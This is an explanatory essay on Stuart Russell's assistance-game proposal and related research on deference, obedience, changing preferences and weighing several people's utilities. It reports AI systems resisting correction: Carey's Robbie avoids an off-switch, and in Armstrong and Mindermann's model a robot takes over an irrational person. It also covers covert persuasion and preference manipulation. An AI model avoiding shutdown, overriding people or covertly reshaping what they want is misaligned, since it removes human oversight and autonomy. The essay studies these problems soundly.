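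The discounting result has a simple explanation. We can add to any reward function a bonus for arriving at a place and a penalty for leaving it, sized so that they cancel out for someone who values next month at 95 per cent of this month. Her behaviour stays the same. For someone who values next month at 96 per cent, the bonus and penalty no longer quite cancel. If the bonus is around a million, about 10,000 is left over every month, enough to outweigh anything else she might care about.

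By contrast, Hong and colleagues' bound grows only in proportion to the error in the discount rate. The two papers differ mainly in which reward functions they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one best-fitting reward function, while Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including contrived ones with million-point bonuses. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by numerical distance, since two reward functions with tiny scores can be numerically close and still rank every policy in opposite orders. They accept that ruling out contrived rewards might avoid their result, as long as the true reward stays in the set. This is awkward for Russell, who wants Robbie to rule nothing out. His broad prior would have to make the contrived rewards very improbable, which is another assumption about what people want.

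### When Harriet's decision is a poor guide

A wrong model of error gives Robbie wrong beliefs about what Harriet wants, and it also affects whether he lets her correct him. In chapter 8, Russell considers a Harriet who sometimes stops good plans and approves bad ones, and finds that Robbie defers to her less. The more randomly she behaves, the more uncertain he has to be about her preferences before he will wait for her decision.

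Russell gives no figures for this, but his hotel example can be extended to provide them. Suppose that Harriet decides in her own interest with probability q, and otherwise decides against it, approving the hotels she would hate and stopping the ones she would like. When she decides well, waiting is worth 18, as in the original example. When she decides badly, it is worth −8, because only the bad bookings go ahead. Waiting is therefore worth 18q − 8(1 − q) = 26q − 8. Booking at once is still worth 10, so Robbie books without asking whenever q is below 18/26, or about 0.69. He is still just as unsure about the hotel, but he no longer expects to learn enough from her answer to justify waiting, so deference requires an informative human decision as well as an uncertain machine.

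The threshold also depends on how good Robbie thinks the plan is. If he believes its value lies between −50 and +50, he will wait as long as Harriet decides well more than half the time. If he believes it lies between −10 and +90, he will wait only if she decides well about 99 times in 100.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for the case in which Harriet is noisily rational and Robbie's belief about the plan follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over his best alternative is

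σ²S − |μ|C

where S is how steeply, on average, her chance of letting him proceed rises with the plan's value to her, and C is the chance that she overrules his best guess. If Robbie is certain, σ² is zero, and any chance that she will overrule him makes waiting a loss. It may seem that designers could fix this by making Robbie more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, though, he was most useful to people when his uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made him defer more but help less, and the sacrifice grew with the number of actions he could choose from.

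Robbie can't measure q by watching Harriet decide, because he can only judge a decision against what he already believes about her values. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to always decide well or always decide badly, and that she has a 60 per cent chance of liking the hotel. If she turns it down, his confidence that she decides well drops from 50 to 40 per cent, because a refusal had a 40 per cent chance if she decides well and a 60 per cent chance if she decides badly. After she refuses ten such hotels, he is 98 per cent sure that she decides badly. Had he started out believing that each hotel was worth between −60 and +40 to her, the same ten refusals would have made him 98 per cent sure that she decides well. His opinion of her competence depends on his prior over her values, and watching her can't correct that prior unless he already trusts her decisions.

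Robbie can remain unsure of Harriet's goal even when she makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes an "inference ceiling" that appears when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose Harriet boils some water. That is her only sensible choice if she wants tea, but if she wants any hot drink, warming some milk would be just as good. If Robbie initially considers the two goals equally likely, he can become only two-thirds sure that she wants tea.

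### Obedience and its price

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, again including Russell, asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) how often a robot should follow orders if it treats each order as evidence of what the person wants. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person who gives the orders. If its model of her is correct, a robot that acts on what it infers she wants does at least as well on average, and eventually does better unless she is perfectly rational. In the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for her. The more irrational she is, the more it gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

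These advantages can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some things the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included things the person didn't care about obeyed more than it needed to, but still ended up doing as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too much in the model rather than too little, which supports Russell's case for a broad prior.

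They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one on its own. If the model often fails to, the robot obeys every order from then on. This test can catch a model that leaves out something the person cares about, such as the colour of the sky, but it would not catch Robbie's mistake about the ten hotels, because a model that allows for bad decisions can explain any refusal.

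Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a mistake in Robbie's own code. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for the assistance game.) Robbie can follow a safe plan worth 1 to Harriet or a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only she knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that Robbie mistakes the −50 for +54. A faulty Robbie then chooses the risky plan whatever Harriet says, since he thinks it is worth at least 2. As a result, she loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can hope to gain in all the other cases together.

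An off-switch helps Harriet only if Robbie cannot get round it. He thinks that shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth 2 or 54, so he will avoid the switch if he can. If the switch stops him by force, she can order the safe plan, switch him off if he disobeys, and expect to gain 0.9. Carey also tried rewarding Robbie for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound Robbie switch himself off. A reward that exactly makes up for what he would lose still lets him avoid the switch whenever doing so brings some small benefit.

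The theorems about deference assume that Robbie's beliefs are correct, but people want an off-switch mainly for when something has gone wrong. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module that engineers can check completely and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. That seems safer, though it gives up part of the appeal of Russell's proposal, in which Robbie wants Harriet to be able to switch it off.

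### Taking over from an irrational person

Armstrong and Mindermann draw a darker conclusion from the work of Milli and colleagues. If Robbie can serve an irrational Harriet better by ignoring some of her orders, he may serve her better still by changing how she acts. In their model he can leave her alone or override her, by anything from propaganda to brain surgery, so that she follows a policy of his choosing. Suppose the best possible policy is worth 100 by her own standards and the one she actually follows is worth 60. Leaving her alone gives 60, and turning her into a perfect pursuer of her own wants gives 100. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if a robot aims only to satisfy an irrational person's preferences as fully as it can, it will take charge of her. Robbie doesn't need any false beliefs for this. He could know exactly what Harriet wants and still take over. (Machines that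 change what people want raise further problems of their own.)

The calculation leaves out any value Harriet places on running her own life. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. If Harriet would lose more than 40 by being overridden, Robbie should leave her alone. But he has to infer that loss as well, and when she insists on making her own bad decisions, she could be showing him how much she values her independence or making another mistake.

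Russell thinks a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. If Robbie is a self-driving car and Harriet is a naughty two-year-old, he should not let her switch him off in the middle of the motorway. That is plainly right, because everyone already knows that a child in a car needs to arrive safely and can't judge how to do it. Robbie would know much less about an adult's needs and judgment. Suppose an adult Harriet orders him to stop because she smells smoke. If he can't smell and has come to believe that she often decides badly, he will drive on, for the same reason that he ignored the child.

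## Preferences that change, conflict or aim at harm

The adult Harriet who smells smoke wants to get out of the car alive, and Robbie fails her only because he misjudges her. In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, Russell turns to people who are harder to serve because they may not know what they like, or may want different things at different times. They also share the world with others and sometimes wish them harm. Some of these complications arise because Robbie lacks a fact he could eventually learn, but others would leave him unsure what to do even if he knew everybody's preferences completely.

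### Discovering a taste and acquiring one

Russell distinguishes preference update, in which a person learns more about what she already likes, from preference change, in which her tastes themselves become different, in the extreme case through drugs or brain surgery. His example of an update is trying durian, a fruit that some people think is the best in the world and others compare to sewage. Russell put off trying it until his book was out. He did not know which side he would take, but there was already an answer, and he could have found it by eating some. Robbie might even know Harriet's preference before she does, if her genes predispose her to hate the taste.

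Suppose Harriet refuses durian in January but buys it every week in June. She may have been going to like it all along, or her taste may have changed in the spring. If Robbie had slipped some into her fruit salad in January, he would have done her a favour in the first case but spoiled the salad in the second. Her shopping is consistent with both explanations, but her reaction to one forkful in January would have been strong evidence for one or the other.

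Robbie can learn little from other choices because Harriet cannot work out what she is choosing. A careers adviser asks her to pick between librarian and coal miner. Her answer depends on how she feels about coal dust, how good a life she thinks she could make of each job, and how long she expects the local mine to stay open. Russell therefore treats such choices as indirect evidence, and defines her preferences by which future she would choose after watching films of two possible future lives. The definition works well if the Harriet who watches the films has a single point of view.

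### Two verdicts on the same cold water

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that people have a single point of view. In one experiment, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds at 15°C, which is still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one.

According to Kahneman, a remembering self makes the choice, judging an episode by its worst moment and its end while mostly ignoring how long it lasted. An experiencing self lives through every second. Suppose each second's pain rates 8 at 14°C and 7 at 15°C. Total pain is then 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. But the average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 7.5 for the long one, so the long one is remembered as less painful.

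Robbie can predict that Harriet will pick the long trial, but he can't tell from her choice whether she wants it or her memory has misled her. Kahneman wavered on this, writing that the remembering self had "simply made a mistake", but also that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want. Russell points out that Harriet need not judge an experience by adding up the value of its moments. She may prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five worth 10 each, although the total is lower, and the memory of one wonderful afternoon can keep her going through years of drudgery.

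That defence is more convincing for a wedding day than for the cold-water trials. Robbie could explain to Harriet that the long trial includes all of the short one, and ask her to choose again. If she switched, he would have good evidence that her first choice was a mistake, on the mild normative assumption that better-informed choices count for more. If she still wanted the long trial, he would have to decide how much her discomfort during the extra 30 seconds should count against her considered choice.

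### A machine that changes what Harriet wants

People's preferences about medical treatment often change greatly once they are seriously ill. Suppose a healthy Harriet tells Robbie never to let doctors put her on a ventilator, and a year later, ill but clear-headed, she asks for one. Both wishes are sincere, and learning more about either would not tell him which to obey. Russell's principles favour the later wish, because they require machines to serve people's current preferences. But Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and he told them to ignore whatever he begged for later. If the sailors had followed Russell's principles, they would have untied him when he begged them to.

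Robbie may also influence Harriet's preferences. If he scores well whenever she is satisfied, he can improve his score by making her easier to satisfy. Russell blames this incentive for how social media algorithms changed their users when they maximized clicks. Forbidding Robbie to affect her preferences at all would not work, because experience shapes preferences and any useful robot changes its owner's experience. For example, Harriet may stop enjoying cooking if she never has to do it.

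Russell suggests that machines learn which processes of preference change people find acceptable. He asks about processes because people who want a particular change in their preferences usually have the new preference already. If Harriet says she would like to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. But she may also think that travelling, joining a lively intellectual community or spending time alone to think would improve her preferences, without expecting them to change in any particular direction. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral. He admits that some people will dispute the label, and that neutrality isn't enough to make a process acceptable, since few people expect to improve their preferences by hitting themselves on the head.

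Russell later helped to test how well a machine could serve a person if it knew exactly how their preferences would change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the person a different reward function for each state of mind. In one example, recast here with Harriet and Robbie, Robbie can show Harriet conspiracy theories. She scores the first one at −100, but it turns her into a believer, and she scores each later one at +100. If leaving her alone scores 0, showing her three in a row scores +100 in total. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, she longs to be a poet but would hate the life once she had it.

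Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of her preferences should count:

| Preferences that Robbie serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | He makes her a conspiracy theorist, because she will enjoy it |
| Those she has at the end | He can do anything to her that she will approve of afterwards |
| Those she has at the start | He pushes her into poetry and keeps her there, miserable; if she starts as a conspiracy theorist, he keeps her one |
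| Those she would have had without him | He can still push her into poetry, and he cannot help her grow beyond what she would have become alone |
| Those she has at each moment, if her preferences develop just as they would have without him | He can often do nothing |
| Those she has right now, ignoring the future | He feeds her clickbait that she soon regrets |
| One set that his designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and serving it may still change her |
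| All of them, acting only if no possible Harriet would rather he did nothing | He can often do nothing |

Robbie faces this problem even though it knows every one of these reward functions. The mathematics doesn't determine which rule to use, either. If the example involved piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, but many parents would want Robbie to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

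Their result does not refute Russell's proposal, because their reward functions cannot directly represent opinions about how preferences change. Adding such opinions might rule out the conspiracy theories and allow the piano. But those opinions can change too. Once Harriet believes the conspiracy theories, she may be grateful for the process that led her to them, and Robbie would again have to choose between an earlier Harriet and a later one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a system that shapes what people come to want passes it as well as one that respects them.

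Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how easily a chatbot can shape opinion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

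This is reassuring about only one covert method, which could be used only when the subject came up. Robbie would have many conversations with Harriet, since she would ask his advice about most things, and he might be persuasive in them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters even when the debaters chose the issue, researched it in advance and stood to win £1,000. It also raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. With coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length, so the AI's advantage seems to lie largely in how much information it can supply.

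The open conversation is not preference-neutral, since the persuader wants to move people in a particular direction, but most people would probably mind it less than the covert arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction may be a better test of an acceptable process than neutrality. Robbie would still have to work out whether he had changed Harriet's preferences or only her beliefs. If she changes her mind about a tax because he has told her who pays it, her underlying preferences may not have changed.

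### Serving more than one person

A common objection to Russell's proposal is that human values differ too much for any machine to learn the right ones. But variation is the easy part of the problem, because there is a fact about what each person likes, even if it differs from person to person. Like a chef, a robot can cater to tastes it does not share. It can avoid cooking meat for a vegetarian household and cook it for the neighbours. It would not need to study eight billion people from scratch, because people have a lot in common and robots can share what they learn.

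The problems get harder when Robbie has to weigh one person against another. He could be loyal to Harriet and ignore everyone else. In Russell's example, her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, so Robbie arranges for the secretary-general's plane to be late. He won't do this if Harriet cares about other people, but he may do worse if she doesn't. Making her legally liable for his actions gives him a reason to avoid getting caught, but he would still jump queues and walk past a stranger having a heart attack to keep her ice cream from melting.

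A Robbie who weighs everyone equally has the opposite fault. If Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, he tells her that people in Somalia need him more and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would not help anyone. Russell suggests that Robbie might owe Harriet some extra loyalty, perhaps in line with what she paid for him, or that society might compensate her for his time. Robbie could not work out how much loyalty he owes her from observing her or the people in Somalia.

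The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding people's utilities, which are numbers that measure how much each person values an outcome. Suppose Robbie acts for Alice and Bob, all three choose between gambles by expected utility, and Robbie is indifferent whenever Alice and Bob both are. Then he must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Because of the indifference condition, only an outcome's utility to Alice and its utility to Bob can matter to Robbie. For each of the three, the utility of a fair coin toss between two outcomes is the average of the two outcomes' utilities. Robbie's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's, plus a constant, because no other function of their utilities always preserves these averages. The theorem does not set the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should make them equal.

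The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the facts. Russell and two colleagues found that when they disagree, the weights have to shift over time towards whoever predicts events better. Suppose Alice wants to go to the cinema and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and puts the chance at 20 per cent. Both are happy if Robbie promises the cinema in rain and the beach in sunshine, because each expects to get their way. If they start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's weight becomes four times Bob's. If they make the same forecasts for five days and it rains every day, her weight becomes about a thousand times his. Bob agreed to this only because he was misinformed, and it seems harsh for his wishes to count for less and less because he forecasts the weather badly.

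Equal weights are also meaningless unless Alice's and Bob's utilities are on the same scale. Suppose Alice values a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1. She will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. She would do the same if the values were −1,000 and +1,000, so Robbie can't infer the scale from her trade-offs. He can't infer it from her random mistakes either. Under noisy rationality, how often she errs depends on her utilities multiplied by how careful she is, so someone who feels everything a thousand times more strongly and is a thousand times less careful makes the same mistakes equally often. If Robbie has to give either Alice or Bob a pinprick, he needs to know how strongly each of them would feel it.

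The economist William Stanley Jevons thought that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone finding out. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, held that comparisons of sensitivity between people have no meaning. Russell is more hopeful and suspects that people differ only modestly in sensitivity. He suggests comparing their brain responses, or asking how many minutes of waiting in an airport each would accept to avoid a pinprick. Brain scans could make a thousandfold difference seem implausible, but only if we assume that similar brains have similar feelings. The airport test assumes that everyone finds waiting equally tedious.

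### When Alice wants Bob to suffer

Adding utilities can turn a helpful machine into an accomplice. Let *a* be Alice's own well-being and *b* be Bob's. Russell writes Alice's utility as *a* + *Cb*, where *C* is how much she cares about Bob. If Bob is indifferent to Alice, his utility is just *b*, and the sum that Robbie maximizes is

*a* + (1 + *C*)*b*

If *C* is −2, Bob's well-being has a weight of −1. Robbie can then raise the sum by hurting Bob, because each unit of well-being that Bob loses is worth two to Alice. If *C* is −0.5, Robbie still protects Bob's well-being but gives it only half weight. Bob can also end up with less because he is kind. If Alice is selfish and Bob gives her well-being half the weight of his own, hers counts for 1.5 in the sum and his for 1. Russell replies that this Bob would not mind, and asks sceptics to imagine that Alice is his newborn daughter.

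Robbie may know exactly how malicious Alice is, but more precise knowledge only makes him better at helping her hurt others. Harsanyi proposed excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum of preferences, arguing that goodwill towards one person never obliges anyone to help hurt another. Russell agrees that designers may cautiously bias machines against such preferences. That is sensible, but it departs from the principle that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and it requires Robbie to recognize which preferences to ignore.

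Envy makes this difficult, and Russell thinks it much more common than sadism. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood, and who said he was happy because his neighbour had lost a wife and all his children. Suppose Alice cares about Bob with a weight of 0.5 and also loses 0.5 for each unit by which he is better off than she is. Her utility is

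*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.5(*b* − *a*) = 1.5*a*

Bob no longer appears in the formula, so Alice acts just like someone indifferent to him. Robbie can't always detect her caring by watching how she treats Bob when he is worse off and she has nothing to envy. Russell pairs envy with pride, the pleasure of being ahead, and if her pride is as strong as her envy, the same formula holds in that case too.

Robbie's best action depends on whether Alice is indifferent to Bob's well-being or both cares about him and envies him. Suppose Robbie can give 10 units of well-being to Alice or 8 to Bob. If Alice is indifferent, giving her the 10 units is better. If she cares and envies, and Robbie ignores the envy as Harsanyi recommends, giving Bob the 8 units is better, because it is worth 8 to Bob and another 4 to Alice, for a total of 12. Ignoring the envy may also do harm, since Russell suspects that pride and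 envy are tied to people's self-respect.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Because of complications like these, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that machines should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, which sometimes don't settle a choice. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. If Robbie assumes that there is always an answer, he will steer her towards one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have him meet the standards of a good assistant, which people would negotiate and which would require him to treat preferences as evidence. A good assistant helps Harriet think through a hard choice without making it for her, tries to calm her when she wants to hurt someone in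 anger, and refuses to hurt that person for her.

This approach handles several of Russell's cases. A good assistant would neither delay the plane nor desert Harriet for Somalia. The approach also needs no common scale for comparing pinpricks. But Russell has a good reply to the claim that preferences are too thin to capture what people value. Preferences, as he defines them, cover whole lives, including how things come about. If Harriet wants to climb Everest for the challenge, a Robbie who carries her to the summit has misunderstood her. Russell also allows machines to follow moral rules where that leads to better results than calculating from scratch, so his Robbie could adopt many of the same standards.

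The reply works less well for the choice between democracy and comfort. If Harriet would have no verdict even after watching both films to the end, then every utility function in Robbie's prior is wrong about her, however broad the prior is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that he should then leave the choice to her for some reason other than expecting to learn the answer from it.

Robbie would still have to interpret people under their proposal. They want a good assistant to remain uncertain about its user's preferences, but accept that it must learn them. They also suggest that where people have not agreed on a standard, machines could follow the one those people would have agreed on. To work that out, Robbie would need to know which of people's objections come from their values and which from ignorance, anger or envy.
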